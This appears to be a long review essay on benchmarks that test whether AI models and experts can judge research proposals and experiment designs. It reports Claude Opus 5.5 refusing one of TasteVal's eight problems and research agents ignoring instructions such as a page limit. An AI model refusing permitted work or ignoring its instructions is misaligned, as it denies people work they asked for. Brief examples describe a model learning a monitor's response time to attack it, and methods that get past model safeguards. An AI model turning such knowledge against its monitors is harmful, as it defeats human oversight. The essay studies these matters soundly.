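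Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, revisited its papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to citation counts among the accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among the rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a proxy for quality, but the pattern matters for proposals too, because someone who has rejected the bad ones still has to choose among the rest.

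### Ten researchers compare AI-written proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built the first benchmark of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They used expert preference as the standard and put most of their effort into finding cases where experts agree. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. Each described a four-month project for one or two people.
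2. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. One question asked what research would help when defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail in real use.
3. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each.
4. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them scored each proposal.
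5. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then everyone revised their scores.
6. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had strong confidence in their scores for both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear more than ten times.

This left 92 pairs. One proposal was to study whether a model that works inside a monitoring system can learn things there that would help it attack the system, such as how long the monitor takes to respond.

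Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers hardly agreed at all. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so partners could not raise the figure just by persuading each other. Guessing would give 50%:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
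| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not help, since overall agreement went from 53% to 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only when researchers were strongly confident after discussion, which was the case in just 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. With so few comparisons, the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck. The evidence is stronger that researchers have some idea which of their opinions other researchers would share.

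Agreement rose by a further 15 percentage points when Baig and colleagues required a two-point gap between the scores, whether the proposals answered the same question or different ones. They estimate human agreement at 77% for the final 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

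### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same pairs, along with the researchers' scoring instructions. Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored about 41% or higher, and none was distinguishable from guessing.

Even the 60% alone is weak evidence. On 92 pairs, a guesser would score that well about 3% of the time, and if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do so about 44% of the time. Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just lucky. When it reasoned more, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

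Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, including about 51 (69%) of those 74. It therefore got only about four of the other 18 right, which is well below chance. In these 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues' explanation is that the models often chose the proposal with the better answer, even though both the models and the researchers had been told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

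So the models lost some marks for applying a different standard, which was not necessarily a worse one, since a person who had asked the question would probably want an answer to it. A model can also gain marks without judging any better. When models could see examples of earlier preferences, they often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that learned enough of these shortcuts could predict the ten researchers' preferences very well and still be no help with a proposal they had never considered.

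### What the filters leave out

Filtering makes the preferences more reliable but narrows what the benchmark can measure. The researchers' strongly confident judgments produced about 980 pairs with different scores. Only 166 of those had a gap of two points, and the limit on how often a proposal could appear cut them to 92. A laboratory with eight good proposals and money for five needs help choosing between proposals of similar quality, and the filters remove nearly all such pairs. A model could therefore score 95% on the remaining pairs and still be no help to that laboratory in choosing.

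Selecting for strong confidence probably also favours familiar subjects, because researchers can be surer about proposals that resemble work they know. If so, the benchmark contains few unusual proposals, for which a good judge would be most valuable.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, and selecting for agreement makes such mistakes more common. Suppose that four experts each judge 100 pairs of proposals. On 60 pairs they have no idea and guess. On 30 pairs each has a 90% chance of picking the better proposal. On the other 10, a misconception that is common in the field gives each of them a 90% chance of picking the worse one. If someone keeps only the pairs on which all four agree, this is what remains on average:

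| Kind of pair | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Experts guess | 60 | 7.5 |
| Experts usually right | 30 | 19.7 |
| Experts usually wrong | 10 | 6.6 |

The filter removes most of the guesses, as intended, but it nearly doubles the share of pairs affected by the misconception, from 10% to 19%. Bowkis and colleagues worry about such cases because a model trained on them would learn the experts' error with no sign that anything was wrong. All ten researchers for TASTE came from two organisations in the same field, so they may well share some misconceptions.

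Time pressure may explain some of the low agreement. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before another hour of discussion. One reader of *TASTE*, writing on LessWrong, doubted that this was enough time to form "a considered opinion". People who decide on real projects can look up earlier work, question the proposer and take longer to decide.

### Arguments, and evaluations that nobody wanted

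Proposals for experiments eventually lead to results, but philosophical arguments may never do so. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three benchmarks that test models on the kind of argument found in philosophy and in forecasts about advanced AI. They hope AI systems will help people understand and plan for the risks of AI, and point out that much of this work gets no practical feedback from experiments. Carlsmith calls such work conceptual research. Their main dataset, LMCA, uses experts' ratings of arguments as its standard.

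An expert's rating of an argument can reflect both how well the argument supports its conclusion and whether the expert already believed that conclusion. For example, an expert who thinks future generations have no moral claims on the living may mark down even a careful argument that they do. Ratings of critiques should be less affected by this, because an expert can reject an argument's conclusion and still see that a critique misreads one of its premises.

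Models still do worse than people at such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models fell short of human performance in one task, rating critiques of philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article from MIT Technology Review.

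In another task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. By the same account, the researchers found none of them useful. This standard is more demanding than TASTE's, where a proposal only had to beat another proposal. It is also closer to the decision that matters, because the scorers design and run evaluations themselves. But "not useful" could describe an evaluation with a fatal flaw, or a sound one that measures something METR already measures well. The result is also less damning for the models if METR's staff rarely find a colleague's first idea useful, which may be the case.

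### Better designs, weaker questions

AI-written designs have done much better in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared proposals by 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, with the work of James Snyder. Snyder is a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's adviser and often writes papers with him. In the test, called SnyderBench, each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

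The graders were language models and doctoral students of American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They made blind comparisons between a model's proposal and a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers. They judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question and which study would teach them more about something important in American politics.

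Models released before 2026 nearly always lost on design. GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers in only 9% of comparisons. The early models tended to propose simple comparisons, such as between states that adopted a policy and states that did not. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. Almost every model released from January 2026 onward won more often than it lost. The newer models looked for *natural experiments*, situations in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For example, a researcher might compare districts where a candidate barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost.

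The comparison favours the models in some ways. Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, and political scientists have become stricter about causal evidence since then. His designs also had to work with data he could get, while a proposal can rely on records that turn out to be missing or on a rule that officials never enforced. In the reading-app example, a plan for forty schools likewise looks better than a finished trial in which six of them quit. But the older models could overpromise in the same way, and their proposals still lost. The newer models have evidently learned something about what makes a causal design convincing.

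The graders found the models' research *questions* substantially less valuable than Snyder's. The choice of papers probably put the models at a disadvantage, because a paper is more likely to become highly cited if many people care about its question. But Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They wonder whether questions in political science can be said to have a quality at all, and suggest that a question may be a "relational good", something people value because a person made it.

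Their own test gives a reason to doubt this. The graders did not know which proposals came from a person, so they could reward human authorship only if they recognised it from the writing. Their verdicts also carried some information despite the lack of agreement, since the models would have won half of the comparisons about questions if graders had chosen at random. Like the experts who compared plans for Goel and colleagues, the graders may share a weak standard that separates Snyder's questions from the models' on average but doesn't help decide which of two particular questions is better.

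### Models that approve unsound plans

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested a narrower judgment, whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall rating. Ho and colleagues labeled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was 2 or less. They dropped papers in between, along with those whose reviewers disagreed widely or were unsure. A model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each remaining paper, leaving out the results. The final set has 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

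Twelve models judged each proposal twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to call it unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the share of proposals that they approved:

| Model | Neutral: sound | Neutral: unsound | Strict: sound | Strict: unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
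| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |

With neutral instructions, the models approved three-quarters of the unsound proposals. Strict instructions reduced these approvals only by making the models reject most of the sound proposals too. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals measures how well the models tell the two apart. On average it hardly changed, falling from 17.8 percentage points to 16.3. For most models, the instructions mainly changed how readily they approved proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its gap grew from 25 points to 39.

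An approval from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose 40% of plans have a fatal flaw. If a model with the average rates under neutral instructions approves the plan of the researcher with the reading-app study, the chance that her plan has a fatal flaw falls only from 40% to 35%. With strict instructions, an approval would lower the chance to 27%, but the model would also reject nearly two-thirds of her sound plans. An approval from GPT-5.4 with neutral instructions would lower it to 24%.

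The models' apparent leniency could come partly from the labels. ICLR's reviewers read whole papers, so they may have called a study unsound because of something in the results, which the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models had, with one researcher per proposal. The models were about as lenient by either set of labels, approving 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those in the same set that ICLR's reviewers had marked as unsound.

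This second set of labels also shows how well the experts agreed. The models' published scores against each set imply the following counts:

| | Researcher: sound | Researcher: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICLR reviewers: sound** | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| **ICLR reviewers: unsound** | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| **Total** | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The two groups agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals (80%), with a kappa of 0.53. This is far better agreement than the researchers for TASTE reached without filters, and better than Kim and colleagues' experts reached on single criticisms, but the task was easier because Ho and colleagues had already removed the borderline papers. The agreement was also lopsided in the same way as at NeurIPS. Researchers who saw only the plan agreed with ICLR's reviewers on 92% of the studies the reviewers thought unsound, but on only 58% of those they thought sound. Some of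 the 50 disagreements over the studies thought sound may have arisen because the extraction lost details, or because good results had reassured the original reviewers.

Ho and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the models' leniency. Papers from 2026, which some of the models could not have seen in training, produced about the same rate of false approvals. A system that searched the literature before judging still approved 66% of the unsound proposals at its best setting. The models can detect obvious flaws, however. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it missed the subtler flaws that led reviewers to give real papers low scores.

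All twelve models are now at least a generation old, so current ones may judge plans better. The older models' leniency still contrasts sharply with the complaint, common among Kim and colleagues' scientists, that AI reviewers are too harsh. The tasks differ, though, because an AI reviewer told to find significant problems will usually produce some, while a model giving an overall verdict must decide whether any of them is fatal.

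### Noisy judges or no single quality

Experts may disagree about a proposal because each of them measures its real quality with some error, or because they want different things, so there is no single quality to measure. Both causes can produce the same level of agreement, such as two experts choosing the same proposal in about 75% of pairs.

- If one proposal in each pair is really better and each expert independently has an 85% chance of identifying it, they agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.
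- If half of all experts care only about how important a project is, the other half care only about whether it is feasible, nobody ever makes a mistake, and the two criteria are unrelated, then experts who share a concern always agree and the others agree half of the time. Overall agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the preferences:

| | Experts make random mistakes | Experts want different things |
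|---|---|---|
| One expert judges the same pairs again months later | Agrees with the earlier choice about 75% of the time | Makes the same choice every time |
| Eleven experts vote | The majority picks the better proposal 99.7% of the time | The majority shows which concern is more common among the voters |
| A model matches the majority perfectly | It can recognise the better proposal | It has learned what most of these experts care about |

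Baig and colleagues have the most direct evidence on which explanation is right. They recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The researchers expect different facts, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% |
| They weigh importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| One of them misread the proposal | 17% |
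| One of them did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements, and more time or better-written proposals would prevent many of these. Another 21% came from people weighting criteria differently, and only these disagreements clearly support the view that there is no single quality to measure. The shares are rough because they depend on how a model interpreted conversations in which people may not have given their real reasons, but they don't suggest that preferences between proposals are mostly a matter of taste.

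Other results also count against the most sceptical view, that there is no quality to detect. ICLR's reviewers agreed with the researchers who judged the plans alone at a kappa of 0.53, and NeurIPS scores predicted which rejected papers went on to attract citations. Experts in these fields evidently share a standard for work that is badly wrong. The sceptical view fits better when the question is which of two competent projects matters more, because the answer depends on what the projects are for. In the reading-app trial, for example, a head teacher and a psychologist could both be right to prefer different comparison groups.

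If errors are the main problem, asking more experts could help, but it may take many of them. The unfiltered agreement of 53% in TASTE would then mean that each researcher identifies the better proposal about 62% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 27 independent researchers to be right 90% of the time. The true agreement rate could also be 50%, in which case adding votes would not help. Baig and colleagues suggest giving researchers only proposals from their own narrow specialities, which should reduce errors without needing as many researchers.

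When experts disagree about what matters, it makes more sense to have them score importance, feasibility and novelty separately than to take a vote. Whoever funds the research can then decide how much each score should count. With separate scores, a model could learn to predict each one without learning one group's priorities.

The largest identified cause of disagreement, different expectations about the facts, doesn't fit either explanation neatly. A researcher who wrongly believes that a technique will work may give the same answer every time, and all of their colleagues may share the mistake, so asking again or asking more people would not expose it. But whether the technique works is a question of fact, and when a proposal takes days rather than months to test, researchers can find out by running the experiment, as they do for the benchmark TasteVal.

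## Experiment designs judged by running them

The most direct way to judge an experiment design is to run it. This replaces a forecast with a measurement and exposes faults that are easy to miss on paper, such as relying on a dataset that doesn't exist.

Judging experiment designs by running them is also expensive. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each for improving how people prompt language models. The projects were small but took about 100 hours each. Wages, bonuses and reviewers' fees come to about $123,000, or $2,850 per idea, at the published rates, excluding computing costs.

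Judging a design by running it doesn't help when the result would come too late to guide the decision, as with the forty-school trial of the reading app, or when running the experiment would be unsafe. Even after the trial, the researcher wouldn't know whether a different design would have been better unless she ran that too. Most of the evidence therefore comes from computer experiments that take hours or days.

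### TasteVal

*Research taste* is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two. It has eight problems in AI development, and the designer has to get the best score on each within 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

The eight problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The designer picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that text predicts new text, averaged over the languages. A sample first experiment gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model reads the same Zulu text more than four times. The designer then decides what to test next, such as whether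 the repetition does harm or whether removing menus and spam would help more.

To keep coding skill out of the results, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models. The *Researcher*, the model they are testing, describes each experiment in words. The *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set. The split doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs itself.

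Twenty-four human experts worked through the same Coder, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Twenty models made six attempts at each problem. These are some of the results, with the best human attempts set at 1:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
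| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per attempt against $9,123). The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets a model's average attempt against the best of about three people. But it also favors them, since most AI researchers would now use AI for this work.

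### What a multiplier of 2.3 means

The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach it. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores.

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that passes 1.0 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes with 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.8 after 10 hours, the weaker model's multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

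A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one problem and 0.25 on another average to 1. Multipliers for single problems often differ by a factor of ten or more. There are only eight problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of them, so the interval for its overall multiplier is wide. With a different choice of problems, its lead could have been much larger or almost nothing.

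Once a model has passed the expert's best score, a direct comparison can't show how far ahead it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result to the human scale.

### Why one trend speeds up and the other does not

Before December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace.

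The likely reason is that the last improvements to a solution are small but take most of the time. Suppose the expert's progress on a problem gives these multipliers:

| Model's final score | Hours the expert took to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

When a model's final score rises 60%, from 0.5 to 0.8, its multiplier roughly triples. A further rise of only 25%, from 0.8 to 1.0, quadruples it. Steadily improving scores can therefore produce a multiplier that grows faster and faster as models approach the expert's level.

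The real results follow this pattern. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the final score rose 3.2-fold and the multiplier rose fourfold. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only 13%, while the multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

So the three-month doubling means that models need less and less computing to match a given solution, not that their solutions are improving faster. That matters a great deal to a laboratory that is short of chips, and *TastyBench*, another benchmark, gives the same shortage as its reason for measuring research taste. The slower trend is the better guide to how good the final result will be.

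### Is it only skill at raising a score?

TasteVal gives the designer a number to raise and scores each attempt in minutes, but most research has no such number. A model could do very well on TasteVal and still be unable to design an experiment that explains anything.

Some of Jaffe and Sherburn's own evidence supports the objection. They had a model search the literature and sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None of these contained an entirely new component, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization" and warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% changed a technique's structure. The lack of invention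 may therefore be due to the problems as much as to the models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four of the problems without showing them a score. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and took away the data for checking progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. These falls could be due to chance, and they exaggerate the models' weakness because the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Since both models lost a similar proportion, Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that models are improving more slowly on messier problems, but two models and four problems are too few to settle the question. The test also leaves out the choice of problem, and they acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure this.

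### A good result from a weak design

TasteVal scores the solution that the Researcher submits, even if the Researcher is wrong about why it works. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, yet on average its final scores were slightly above the best human scores.

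Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and a designer tries 20 changes that make no difference. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above average. If the variation came from training, that model really is better than the others, so it is sensible to submit it. But the designer will wrongly believe that the change helped, and may build the next project on it.

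The reading app shows that a flawed trial can be much more likely than a sound one to produce a positive result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the app works. A sound trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if there is one and a 5% chance of reporting one if there isn't. A flawed trial uses a test that resembles the app's exercises, so the app group scores higher 90% of the time whether or not the app teaches reading.

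| | Sound trial | Flawed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 27.5% | 90% |
| Chance that the app works, after a positive result | 87% | 30% |
| Chance that the app works, after a null result | 8% | 30% |

Anyone who judged the two designs by their success would choose the flawed one, even though the researcher would learn nothing from its result. Even a null result from the sound trial would save her from buying an app that probably doesn't work. To judge a design fairly by running it, someone has to check its conclusion against something else. Kuroki and colleagues could do this in their simulated chemistry problem because they knew which mechanism was correct. In real research, the closest equivalent is to repeat the study with a different design.

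### Ideas that looked better on paper

Si and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for 43 research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Experts in language processing had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Reviewers had scored the written proposals in an earlier study. Each of 43 researchers then chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Other reviewers scored the resulting papers. Neither group of reviewers knew where the ideas came from.

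| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, although the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

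The first reviewers seem to have systematically overrated the AI ideas, so adding more reviewers like them would not have helped. Random mistakes by the first reviewers can't easily explain a drop in the averages, and if the second reviewers had simply been harsher, the scores for the human ideas would have dropped as much.

Their comments suggest how it happened. Reviewers of the proposals often took success for granted. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". They hardly mentioned missing comparisons or high computing costs, which later reviewers noticed once they had results. One AI-generated idea impressed people partly because it called for a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness.

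Six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones lost a human evaluation in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six. Effort may also have contributed to the gap, since people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so effort probably explains only a small part of the gap.

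Scores given before the ideas were run were also a poor guide to which ones would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after running was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few ideas, a moderate correlation is still possible, at least for the human ideas, where the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6.

This gives the researcher with the reading-app study a reason to distrust a favourable impression of a plan, but some of the faults were easy to find without running anything. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. She can check for faults like these in minutes.

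Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the results in TasteVal suggest that current models design much better experiments. But a designer in TasteVal can learn from each result and try again, usually more than 20 times. The ideas in this study had to work more or less as written, and the forty-school trial would have to as well.

### Predicting which idea will win

Experts might do better at a narrower question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two ideas had scored higher on a set of benchmarks, and took the answers from results in published papers. For example, people might predict which of two methods gets past a model's safeguards more often.

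Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raised this to just 60%. Each specialist sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

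These results fit the prediction that experts are much worse at telling which designs will succeed than at finding faults in them, but different experts did the two tasks. The experts also had little time, and both ideas in each pair came from research that someone had thought worth publishing.

Language models did no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, even with a tool for finding related papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77% on 1,585 new ones. It got 29 of the specialists' 45 pairs right, or 64.4%.

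The model may have learned some shortcuts. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features it might favour in an idea, such as complexity or specialisation. On average, the model was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when the winning idea didn't. They also tried it on 33 comparisons from the then unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' study. It got 21 right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

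Records of past experiments seem to help most. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) covers over 2,600 experiments in nine settings. Giving models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for changes that nobody had tried in the same setting. This could improve the rankings more than switching to another model or letting it reason longer. A laboratory with good records, including records of its failures, may therefore get better predictions than an outsider using the same AI system.

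Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction, on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. They showed models the earlier experiments in an attempt and asked them to predict the score of the next one. The simplest method is to predict the same score as last time. Models have now closed about half of the gap between that method's accuracy and the limit set by chance variation in training. If the trend continues, they will not close 90% of it until late 2030. Models have improved much faster at designing experiments than at predicting their results, perhaps because a designer who guesses wrong can learn from the result.

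### Knowing which predictions to trust

Predictions that are often wrong can still be useful if a researcher knows which ones to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Writing the questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, even though other scientists had already done the experiments.

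The models answered 14 to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Neither score is impressive, since 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each of those had one right option, guessing on them and getting every other question wrong would give about 10 to 13% overall.

Experts and models differed much more in how well their feasibility ratings matched their accuracy. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence didn't predict their accuracy any better.

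If experts gave only the highest and lowest ratings, then to be right on 20 out of 100 questions overall, they would have to rate 20 as predictable and get 16 of those right, along with 4 of the other 80. A laboratory could then skip the 20 experiments rated predictable and be wrong about four results. With a model that is right 20% of the time in every rating group, the laboratory couldn't safely skip any.

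Models were more accurate on the questions that experts had rated as predictable, so the researcher could decide for herself whether a result is predictable before she asks an AI system to predict it. Background notes written by the system itself usually made its answers worse, while notes from experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year old. Current models may well predict more accurately, but that would not by itself make their confidence a reliable sign that a prediction is right.

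### Proposals compared with later papers

Checking whether other researchers later do something similar to a proposal takes fewer resources than running it. Anthropic's TASTE relied on experts' preferences, while *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what a research community published after a cutoff date. It measures how closely the models predict which earlier work researchers build on, which problems they take up and which methods they develop.

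The researchers behind it caution that a close match doesn't show that a proposal is good, and that a proposal with no match may be a good idea that nobody pursued. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, likewise describes matching a proposal to a target paper as recovering a reference. A model could score well by proposing whatever is popular. If most reading researchers compared apps with ordinary lessons next year, a proposal to do the same would score better than a proposal to compare apps with printed books, even if the second comparison were more informative.

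To test whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had overlooked, *IdeaTaste* showed them to experts alongside human papers that also had no match, without revealing which were which. The experts thought the AI proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed. But the comparison favours the human papers, because the people who wrote them had usually run their experiments already and could drop projects that failed, while the AI proposals had not been filtered in this way.

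## Case studies and records of use

Most of the tests so far gave people or AI systems one part of a research project, such as a draft to criticise or an experiment to plan. Case studies follow a project from the question to the finished paper, while surveys and usage records show how scientists use AI in their own work. These sources also show what people and agents do with a critique.

### Shadow evaluations

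In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced a test they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an AI agent the main question of a paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

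Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models, and additional credit for renting chips.

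The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests, mostly on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Neither agent started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored some of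 their instructions, including a nine-page limit.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail in these ways. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had made no progress. However, a further run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Both models now have stronger successors.

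### Criticism answered with caveats

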